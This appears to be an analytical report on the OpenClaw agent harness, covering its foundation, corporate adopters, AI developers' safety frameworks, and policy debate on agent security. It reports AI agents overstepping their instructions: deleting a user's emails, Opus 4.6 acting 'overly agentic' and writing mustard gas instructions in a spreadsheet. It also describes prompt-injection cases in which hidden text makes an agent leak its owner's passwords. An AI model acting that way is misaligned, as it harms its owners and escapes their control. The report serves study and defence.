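The promised foundation took several months to set up. *OpenClaw Foundation*, a set of anonymous notes on a talk given on 17 April, describes it as almost operational but still waiting for a US bank account, which Steinberger found slow to get as a foreigner. According to the notes, a weak source but plausible on this point, the founders wanted to pay full-time maintainers and keep the project's intellectual property and direction outside OpenAI, so that nobody could say OpenAI had bought OpenClaw.

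By early August the Foundation was a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity. Dave Morin, Steinberger's ally in the talks with Anthropic, became its first external board member. The Foundation also has a charter and a technical steering committee. In its launch announcement, OpenClaw's leadership introduced ten full-time employees, six in engineering and four in operations, but did not list the board or committee members.

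OpenAI is one of four major donors named in the announcement, along with the University of Michigan, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. Michigan gave the most, though the Foundation published no amounts. Offline Holdings is probably connected to Morin, whose investment firm is called Offline Ventures. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor on 9 September. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) lists governance and the security of running agents among the company's aims.

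Steinberger has kept control of the software. In March, *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), an episode of the business podcast This Week in Startups with Morin as guest, said that Steinberger retained "directional control". The Foundation wrote in its announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Vincent Koc, the chief architect, leads day-to-day engineering, and he still held that post in late November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). The Foundation publishes the releases, including version 2.0 in August, but Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, makes the final decision on what goes into them.

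The number of people this affects is hard to determine. The Foundation claims 4.5 million new "claws" every week but does not explain what it counts. That weekly figure is higher than the total number of users The Next Web had reported in May. Franzen (2026) writes in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that public interest had fallen substantially since a peak in March.

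### What OpenAI's support brings, and what it may cost

OpenClaw badly needed help in February, when Steinberger was still running it more or less alone. OpenAI gave him a salary and colleagues who study how models fail, and paid for the project's heavy use of AI models. He now leads Claw Labs, an OpenAI team that works to improve both OpenClaw and the company's own products. OpenAI also contributed Codex Security, a tool for finding vulnerabilities, and ran the programme behind the Trail of Bits audit.

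The arrangement could also help with prompt injection, since a model's resistance to it depends on training. Someone who has seen thousands of people give agents access to their inboxes should be able to tell OpenAI's researchers which attacks matter in practice. It is not publicly known whether this has happened.

So far, OpenClaw has made more progress on fixing bugs than on changing its defaults. Version 2.0, released six months after OpenAI hired Steinberger, still left the sandbox off by default. Franzen credits that release with stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and better auditing, which are useful to a company with an administrator. A non-technical person using it at home would have to know that the sandbox exists to turn it on.

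The worry about OpenAI's influence starts with Steinberger, who makes technical decisions for a program that also runs on Claude, Gemini and many other models while working for OpenAI, a competitor. Days after he announced his new job, he said OpenClaw would drop support for Google because Google had suspended users. The suspensions gave him a reason unconnected with OpenAI, and the developers later listed Google among the providers that matter to them. Even so, an independent director would have been in a better position to make that threat.

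OpenAI's models have also become the best supported. The developers write that these models, running through Codex, get "the most complete version" of the new experience. They intend to bring the same ideas to other models and had already built an experimental tool search for them, but it was not yet on by default. Codex's automatic reviewer works only when Codex runs the cycle, so a user's choice of model affects which safety features are available. OpenAI's models could have gained this advantage without favouritism, since OpenAI wrote Codex for its own models and Steinberger's team knows it well.

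The Next Web argues that the Foundation gives OpenAI "deniability", because OpenAI gains subscribers from OpenClaw while a separate charity is responsible for the software when something goes wrong. Steinberger responds that OpenAI hired him and not OpenClaw, and that the Foundation has sponsors instead of owners. Morin calls the Foundation the "Switzerland of AI" and says it will keep the project independent wherever Steinberger works.

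Several facts support Steinberger and Morin. Users can still switch models, and anyone who dislikes the project's direction can copy the code and start their own version. Competitors have kept contributing, as Anthropic did with OpenClaw's caching. But few users will leave a popular program because one model works slightly better in it, so OpenAI could benefit a good deal without closing the project. The Foundation could address much of the concern by publishing who sits on its board, whether the board can overrule Steinberger, and when he must step aside from decisions that affect his employer's competitors.

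### Microsoft

In February, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared OpenClaw to a virus because of its security risks. By May, Microsoft had a programme called Project Lobster and was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw. It then announced Microsoft Scout, a set of always-on business agents that use OpenClaw's technology. Nadella called them the first "enterprise grade Claws".

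Microsoft's reversal was only partial, because it changed the part Nadella had objected to, a program taking over its owner's access. Each Scout agent has its own identity. This generally lets a company give an agent fewer permissions than the employee it works for, see which of the two performed an action, and shut off the agent without locking out the person. OpenClaw's usual arrangement, in which the agent acts as its owner, makes all three difficult.

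The OpenClaw Foundation, whose partners include Microsoft, also says Scout has business-level security and controls but gives no details. Microsoft contributes code to OpenClaw itself and is helping build a Windows companion app, so some of its work could reach ordinary users.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA, whose chips run most AI models, launched its version, NemoClaw, at its GTC conference in March. One command installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models and OpenShell, a secure environment for running the agent. The Next Web also mentions features for regulatory compliance. Among the large companies, NVIDIA made security the most visible part of its offer. According to ET Newsroom's *The Speed Is the Story*, NVIDIA presented a security system for OpenClaw on stage eight weeks after OpenClaw's rise.

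NemoClaw's installation includes the protected environment, which addresses the problem that OpenClaw had left to its users. This protection matters more with a local model, because no developer filters the agent's requests.

NVIDIA had a commercial reason to remove companies' doubts about running agents all day on their own hardware. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the conference that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy. According to the Foundation, industrial software firms such as Siemens and Cadence already use NemoClaw to build agents for engineering work, including verifying chip designs.

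### Meta

Meta was interested in Steinberger, and Zuckerberg reportedly tried OpenClaw himself. The company had just bought Manus, which makes AI agents, in a deal worth billions of dollars. But that February, Meta and other AI firms restricted OpenClaw's use over security fears, according to a headline on Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026).

These two positions are compatible, because a company can want to hire someone who understands personal agents and still keep an early version of his program away from its confidential data. After Steinberger chose OpenAI, Meta released Manus as a desktop agent that competes with OpenClaw.

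### Tencent, Z.ai and other Chinese companies

Chinese developers adapted OpenClaw early to work with DeepSeek's models and Chinese messaging apps. By 12 March, WeChat's owner Tencent and the model developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had announced services based on it. Tencent's services include ClawPro, a platform for businesses. Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen also sell flat-rate coding plans, which OpenClaw's documentation suggests to users who want a subscription. These plans gave people who could no longer use a Claude subscription another way to avoid paying by the token.

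Tencent has done the most for OpenClaw's own security. It assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub, the skill directory where researchers had found malicious skills. No other adopter covered here is known to have put staff on the directory. Tencent also set up a direct line for its internal security team and the project to exchange information about vulnerabilities.

OpenClaw products from large companies were not necessarily safer. Tencent's QClaw and Z.ai's AutoClaw had the two worst results in the tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues, though the products' models may partly explain this.

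The table compares the adopters. "Not known" means that public accounts of the product give no specific safeguard or reason.

| Company | Main response | Safeguards it added | Safety reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hired Steinberger, allowed ChatGPT logins and funded the Foundation | Codex Security, an outside audit and optional approval of risky actions | None in Altman's announcement, though Steinberger mentioned safety |
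| Microsoft | Tested ClawPilot and announced Scout | A separate identity for each agent, with controls for businesses | Yes, Nadella's warning about security |
| NVIDIA | Launched NemoClaw | An isolated environment, OpenShell | Yes, security for businesses |
| Meta | Tried to hire Steinberger and restricted OpenClaw's use | Limits on use | Yes, according to press reports |
| Tencent | Launched ClawPro and other services | Staff for OpenClaw's security and for ClawHub | Not known for its own services |
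| Z.ai | Launched OpenClaw-based services and sold a flat-rate plan | Not known | Not known |

### China limits use in state bodies and banks

While these companies adopted OpenClaw, the Chinese government told government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks in March to restrict it on office computers. The government was concerned that agents might delete or leak data without authorisation, and objected to the energy they used. In February the industry ministry had warned only about improper configuration.

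At about the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. Investors looked for companies that might profit from what they called the lobster trade. National regulators and local officials had partly different goals, but their policies can coexist because the restrictions applied to organisations that hold state secrets or other people's money, and left private companies free to develop and sell agents.

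The restrictions also differed from Anthropic's and Google's limits on subscriptions, which left an agent's permissions unchanged. A bank that keeps OpenClaw off its computers protects its records whichever model the agent would have used, including one that runs locally. This also rules out carefully isolated agents that might have been safe, and it does nothing for a private user who runs OpenClaw with the sandbox off. But it needs no cooperation from the model developer or the OpenClaw project, and the bank's own staff can check whether it is working.

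## What the developers' safety frameworks covered, and whether any was applied

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a published safety framework in force when OpenClaw spread, but none appears to have applied it to OpenClaw. The frameworks cover harm on the scale of mass deaths or vast economic damage, and the companies use them to assess their own models, mostly before release. A stolen password is far too small a harm to fall under them. A serious cyberattack could fall under OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, but Anthropic's had no threshold for cyberattacks.

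### The versions in force

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in effect until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced it (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). Version 3.1 followed on 2 April, two days before the subscription cutoff, and version 3.2 on 29 April, according to Anthropic's list of versions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in effect throughout the period. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in effect until Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April.

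| Framework | Risk domains | Threshold for cyberattacks | What starts an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | None, only "ongoing assessment" | A notably more capable model, or six months of better techniques for using an existing one |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research | None | A report due every three to six months, or the release of a significantly more capable model |
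| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two, High and Critical | A new or changed deployment that might reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) | One, "Cyber uplift level 1" | The first release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities |

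Under all four texts, each company assesses its own models and the systems it builds from them. None of the texts requires a company to assess a harness that someone else wrote, although all three companies had reason to use harnesses in their tests.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before releasing a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction. The policy set a separate threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It listed cyberattacks as a capability that needed more study, and Anthropic promised to consult experts, run specialised tests and consider limiting access to models with advanced cyber skills.

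A full assessment by Anthropic was due when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one fully tested. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. An assessment was also due after six months of accumulated advances in getting more out of a model, including advances in agent scaffolding, another term for a harness. Progress in harnesses could therefore lead Anthropic to retest an old model, but the arrival of one popular harness would not by itself trigger a test.

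Two other clauses reached beyond Anthropic's own products. One required Anthropic to document how models under ASL-3 would meet the standard even in "a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. The other committed it to prepare procedures for incidents, including "severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in deployed models", and to restrict access in emergencies that it could not handle in any other way. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.)

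In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It also began publishing Risk Reports on all its publicly deployed models. The list of governance commitments no longer includes the one on incident procedures.

One new threshold, "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", partly resembles the OpenClaw problem. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that can act with some autonomy and stealth. OpenClaw has the access and the autonomy. However, the threshold covers only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, and Anthropic expected it to apply first to AI used within major AI companies.

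### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to such harm, OpenAI can measure it, the danger is new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

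A model reaches the High cyber threshold if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model at the Critical threshold could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

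OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, and significant changes in how customers can use an existing model. OpenAI tests models with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and treats the result as a minimum estimate of their capabilities, since someone may later build a better scaffold. After release, OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

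### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company sets a lower alert threshold in its tests so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the level. Before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, the company must write and approve a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that it has reduced the risk enough.

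The framework comes closest to addressing outside harnesses in its testing instructions. Testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding so that they also assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model", a category that includes OpenClaw. Google DeepMind can also update a safety case after release if monitoring of the model in use shows a need, but the wording leaves that decision to the company.

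### First case: a leaked credential

Suppose hidden text in an email makes an OpenClaw agent send its owner's passwords to a stranger. The model the agent uses has already passed its developer's tests and is on sale to the public.

**OpenAI.** The case does not meet the definition of severe harm. It would also fall outside the rules on which deployments to test, because OpenAI has released nothing new. OpenAI did let subscribers connect OpenClaw to their ChatGPT accounts in February, but even a significant change in deployment conditions counts under those rules only if it makes OpenAI's earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". API customers could already run OpenClaw on the same models, so the login probably changed the price of an agent more than its abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company,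 decides doubtful cases.

An appendix to the framework lists controls that would have helped. OpenAI suggests sandboxing, limited credentials and human approval of the agent's actions to guard against a model that causes harm on its own, including one that an attacker has subverted. OpenClaw leaves much the same controls off by default. For a model with High cyber capability, however, OpenAI requires such safeguards only for large-scale use inside the company. For release to customers, it requires safeguards against malicious users, although in this case the agent's owner is the victim.

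Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, a leaked password did not fall under any of the thresholds, which covered weapons and automated AI research. The clause on third-party environments didn't apply either, because OpenClaw was not Anthropic's partner and the ASL-3 standard was meant to keep people from misusing a dangerous capability, whereas here the attacker exploited a weakness. The incident clause fit better, since susceptibility to prompt injection is arguably a vulnerability in a deployed model. One theft would hardly have been severe, but a single malicious message that worked on thousands of agents might have been. From 24 February, the framework no longer included the incident clause, and the harm was still far too small to meet the sabotage threshold.

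The cyber domain in Google DeepMind's framework covers models "assisting in" the execution of an attack, which loosely describes an agent that follows a thief's instructions. However, the procedure depends on a model reaching a critical level, which requires severe harm. Monitoring after release would not help much either, because the company writes a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level.

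### Second case: a cyberattack the user orders

Suppose a user tells an OpenClaw agent to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records, and the agent finds a flaw, writes the attack and carries it out overnight.

OpenAI's relevant procedure starts months earlier, when it tests the model for cyber capability with tools attached. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, describes OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations, acted against accounts that misused it and reserved some capabilities for trusted users. It had first used this approach for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The safeguards cover both ChatGPT and the API, so they should apply to an OpenClaw agent that connects through either.

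In January, by contrast, these High-level safeguards would not have applied to an OpenClaw user with a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.2. After 5 March, a successful attack on the hospital would be evidence that the safeguards had failed, and OpenAI would have to investigate. The review would cover OpenAI's own monitoring and training, but not OpenClaw's defaults, which OpenAI could not order the project to change.

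Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework led to cyber tests, but it had no cyber threshold, so no score on them could trigger required safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a chapter of cyber evaluations, including attacks on websites and networks and an assessment by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Version 3.0 has no cyber threshold either, so it doesn't cover the case unless the attack also threatens something like a global catastrophe. Anthropic could still block the request or suspend the user under its usage policy.

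**Google DeepMind.** The company starts an assessment when it first releases a model, and tests the model with suitable scaffolding. If the model falls short of the critical level, Google DeepMind considers the severe risk acceptable and the assessment ends. If the model reaches that level, the safety case can rely on measures such as account moderation and user verification. The company may also weigh the "historical incidence and severity of related events", so attacks by OpenClaw agents could count as a reason for stronger safeguards. This is the clearest way any of the frameworks could take OpenClaw's record into account.

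Testing with tools covers much of this case, because a model that can break into a network with a specialist harness may well be able to do so through OpenClaw. It does not measure how many more unskilled people would attempt a break-in if they had a free, popular harness. None of the three procedures applies if the user runs another company's open-weight model at home.

### The search for a response through a framework

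A developer that used its framework to respond to OpenClaw might have said so in a system card, risk report, framework update or public statement. The four frameworks compared above do not mention OpenClaw, and three of them were written before it existed. Five web searches for OpenClaw alongside these kinds of documents found no system card, risk report or framework from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that names it.

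The system cards published in those months include Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) in April, and the cards for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Searches of these documents found no response to OpenClaw under a developer's safety framework. The searches could have missed a passing mention, since the Opus 4.6 card alone runs to more than 200 pages.

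The companies' public statements support the same conclusion. Anthropic objected to a name, according to Steinberger, and later justified its subscription rules by citing the strain on its systems. Google gave a similar reason for suspending accounts, and Altman explained hiring Steinberger by pointing to future products. No company invoked its framework in these announcements.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have privately considered OpenClaw and decided that the company's framework did not apply, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets its policy, may have done the same. Neither company has to publish such a decision. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that no developer publicly responded through its framework, but it doesn't show whether any did so internally.

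However, the frameworks had already shaped the models that OpenClaw called, so their protections applied whether or not the developers knew that OpenClaw existed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, which includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. An OpenClaw user who asked for such help would have encountered those filters. A hacker who used GPT-5.4 after March would also have encountered protections.

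Some model developers did test their models inside OpenClaw, but to show how well the models performed. *WildClawBench* is a set of 60 tasks with a leaderboard of models running in the OpenClaw harness. Its maintainers report that Tencent published scores on it in May for a preview of its Hunyuan3 model, and that ByteDance used it in June to evaluate Seed2.1. By July the leaderboard included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Developers can evidently run a standard set of tests in a third-party harness, and a safety team could presumably run a standard set of attacks there too.

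### Usage policies and security advice

Most of the rules that applied to OpenClaw users were in the companies' usage policies, which govern what customers may do with a model. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.4 card that its policies apply to all its services, so they cover requests made through third-party software. Anthropic treats its usage policy as separate from its safety framework and uses the policy for harms that are not catastrophic.

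A usage policy is of some use when someone orders an attack on a hospital, because the order breaks the policy and the developer can suspend the account if its monitoring detects the attack. The policy does little when an owner's passwords leak, because the owner has broken no rule and the thief may not be a customer.

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also warned that internet access exposes a coding agent to prompt injection and credential leaks. It advised users to limit the agent to trusted sites and review its output. Users of OpenAI's cloud version could restrict the agent by setting a list of permitted sites for each project.

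Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance specifically on OpenClaw. IMDA told users to add their own external controls, such as restricting who can post in the agent's chat channel or requiring explicit human approval for certain actions. It also warned that owners may not know what data an agent will access or disclose, and that the agent could, for example, accidentally disclose data to the model's developer.

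### Prompt-injection results in system cards

In these documents, prompt-injection tests come closest to assessing the first case. OpenAI reported two in the GPT-5.4 card. In both, the malicious instructions were in material that a tool returned to the model. One test used connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and the other used function calls, the general way a program gives a model tools. A perfect score is 1.

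| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through connectors | 0.781 | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| Attacks through function calls | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.978 |

The second row is probably more relevant to OpenClaw, which supplies its own tools. Scores in that row fell slightly from each model to the next. OpenAI cautions that both tests use examples from the same data as the model's training, so they don't show how well the model would resist new attacks. This may explain why the scores are so much better than the results of Zhang and colleagues, who kept rewording their attacks until most of them worked.

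Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 against a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. It also ran separate tests of the model's coding, computer use and web browsing against adaptive attackers, who change their approach when an attempt fails. These tests are closer to what an OpenClaw agent faces. But OpenClaw combines all three kinds of work with chat messages and long-term memory, so an attack may enter through one and do damage through another.

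OpenAI published tougher results in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. Across the three models in the series, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

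Those rates are low for a single message, but an attacker can send many, and an agent that reads its owner's inbox every half hour gives each one a chance to work. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and TechRepublic notes that the percentages don't give the probability of a breach in actual use.

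### Tests of unrequested actions

The same cards contain evidence on agents exceeding their instructions, which is how Summer Yue lost her emails. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 on a test of avoiding accidental destructive actions, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex. In a harder test, OpenAI asked the model to undo its own changes after a long task while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 for preserving that work, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but this is still poor for an agent with access to someone's only copy of a file.

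OpenAI had also changed how GPT-5.4 asks for confirmation when it operates a computer, training it to follow a written policy that developers using the API can adapt to their own products. The model scored 1.00 for seeking confirmation of financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.94 for other actions. These results depend on the policy the model receives, and the developer of an outside harness can relax that policy.

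Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was at times "overly agentic", taking risky actions without first asking the user. It concluded that none of the problems it had found, including this one, was serious enough to affect the release. Anthropic also found signs that its safety training works less well when the model operates a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that, in one pilot test, the model wrote instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. The model behaved differently in different surroundings, which suggests that results from a developer's own products may not carry over fully to OpenClaw.

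### What the law required

The frameworks began as voluntary policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that later drew on them.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but far higher than the harm from the theft of one person's passwords.

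The hospital attack could qualify if enough people were hurt. SB 53's definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and an agent that works while its user sleeps might meet that condition. Even then, the developer would only have to report the incident. The law does not require model developers to inspect or approve the harnesses their customers use.

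Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company deals with SB 53 outside that policy, so it may still have covered cyber risk for legal purposes. In April Anthropic reported that it had tested Claude Mythos Preview under both the policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It also tested the model's cybersecurity skills, and decided not to make the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities.

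The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code covers severe risks, including cyberattacks, and commits developers to track and report serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on the hospital would probably call for such a report once the developer learned that its model was involved. A leak of one person's passwords probably would not, though a mass leak of personal data might.

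SB 53 and the EU code therefore do not appear to have required the companies to assess OpenClaw between January and April. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

### Revisions later in 2026

Google DeepMind made the most relevant change. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels, which start an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, says the company also adopted stricter security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Earlier assessment might bring forward safeguards against the hospital attack, but it would not help the owner of the leaked passwords,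 because assessments still depend on what the model can do.

Anthropic revised its policy several more times and reached version 3.4 on 8 July (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). The main sections stayed the same. When it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, its tests under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8). For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic based its assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it had already assessed (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5). It continued to test for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents in its separate work on agentic safety, which it also describes in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

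OpenAI acted quickly in August on a result from its own tests. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after test results came in over the previous few days. OpenClaw had by then been generating security reports for more than six months, but none of them was the kind of evidence that starts this procedure.

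## Should safety frameworks cover agents built by outsiders?

The developers' frameworks did not require them to assess OpenClaw, but that leaves open whether they should have. Much of the public argument dates from March 2026, when companies, researchers and trade associations answered a request from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for advice on securing AI agents. NIST (2026) wanted the answers for voluntary guidelines, including ways to constrain and monitor what an agent can reach. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies. NIST asked about agent security in general, not developers' safety frameworks, so this section partly reconstructs positions from what people wrote about who is responsible for an agent.

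### Keeping frameworks for catastrophic risks

A safety framework can require a company to delay a release or stop developing a model, and it is easier to hold the company to that if the framework has a few clear thresholds for very large harms. If the framework also covered stolen passwords and deleted emails, the company would have to handle thousands of cases, which would take up the time of the people who test whether models can help with biological weapons. Ordinary security already has established methods, and whoever installs an agent is best placed to use them.

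The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, comes close to this position. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) defines the Forum's work as managing "the most significant national security and public safety risks". It lists unsafe configuration as one of four main dangers of agents. It asks the government for research and guidance on agent security, but does not propose that developers' frameworks cover unsafe configuration. Anthropic wrote in its own filing that model developers should make models robust, and pointed deployers to sandboxing, limited access, monitoring and audit logs. TechNet (2026), a trade association, noted that agents interact with systems "beyond the developer's full control". None of the three wrote that frameworks should exclude outside harnesses, so that conclusion is an inference.

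Some frameworks are broader. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes. US law may move toward the narrower focus. The FRONTIER Act, a bill described in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, would bring the approach of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law, with definitions of catastrophic risk.

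This position is weak because it relies on users who can't do their part. Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that newcomers were asking him what a terminal was. He advised them not to use OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway.

### Extending frameworks to popular harnesses

No one appears to have argued in print that a developer's safety framework should cover a harness written by someone else, so the case for it has to be put together from premises that several sources accept.

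When a developer releases a model under its framework, it judges the risk acceptable based on assumptions about how people will use the model. If a new harness gives the model access to many people's files and passwords, those assumptions may no longer hold, and the developer, which is also paid for this use, should reassess the risk.

The main premise came from Anthropic itself, which told NIST that an agent has four layers: the model, its tools, the harness and the environment it runs in. The last two largely determine what happens when something goes wrong. Anthropic wrote that if a model falls for the same prompt injection in a tight sandbox and on a machine full of credentials, the failure is identical but the consequences differ.

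Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that security evaluation must cover more than the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats safety as a property of the whole system and includes a case study of an NVIDIA research assistant. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI to include agents built on the most capable models. A developer that adopted this definition in its safety framework would have to consider OpenClaw running on its model.

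De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, comes closest to arguing that safety frameworks should cover agents built by outsiders, but she would probably find this inadequate. She argues that rules built around individual models miss harm that arises between systems, and calls for measures "different in kind", such as monitoring across companies, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Her account of the name dispute is also a weak example, because she presents it as Anthropic's response to OpenClaw's security problems, while Steinberger describes friendly emails about a name.

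### Relying on other tools

Much of the trouble with OpenClaw can be traced to a specific default, an unvetted skill or a missing check, and someone other than the model developer was usually closest to the cause. On this view, fixing each cause directly makes more sense than extending a safety framework written for catastrophic risks.

This position has the most open support. Anthropic wrote that an ecosystem of tools can stay open without being dangerous if trusted parties curate it. It asked NIST to describe secure defaults for tool builders and the vetting to expect from marketplaces. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild*, an article first published by the Alan Turing Institute, also calls for agents that are secure by default, because some people will always misuse them or make mistakes. It concedes that many precautions, such as running OpenClaw on a separate machine, make the agent much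 less useful.

Others want to control access. *Security considerations for artificial intelligence agents*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes standard credentials that would reserve the most powerful cyber capabilities for traceable, expert users. Currently, each lab runs its own access scheme with opaque criteria. According to Wallsten and Lam, the most common request to NIST was to extend its existing security standards to agents. Several respondents also wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, since a model's refusals are unreliable.

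None of these sources makes a detailed case for liability, so this argument is also a reconstruction. Under liability, a company would have to pay for harm it could have foreseen and cheaply prevented, which would give it a reason to act without a regulator choosing the method. Wallsten and Lam expect that even a voluntary NIST standard would become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits. But it is unclear whom the user of a free program would sue, since OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability.

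Relying on other tools has a drawback, because no one in particular has to use them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organisations to recognise where their own control ends and they depend on shared agreements or public infrastructure. Someone running OpenClaw at home reaches that point much sooner. For example, the sandbox is still off by default, according to the OpenClaw documentation.

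A person can hold parts of all three positions, as Anthropic's filing shows. People disagree mainly about what a model developer is obliged to do when the harness's authors and users have not acted. The answer depends largely on four factual questions.

### How severe the harm could become

The known harm from OpenClaw is mostly stolen credentials, lost files and unwanted messages. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) explains how it might grow. When agents take each other's output as input, a malicious instruction can pass from one agent to the next, and the attacker gains whatever access each agent has. An assessment of Moltbook's first 72 hours found 506 prompt injection attacks, most of them by a single actor.

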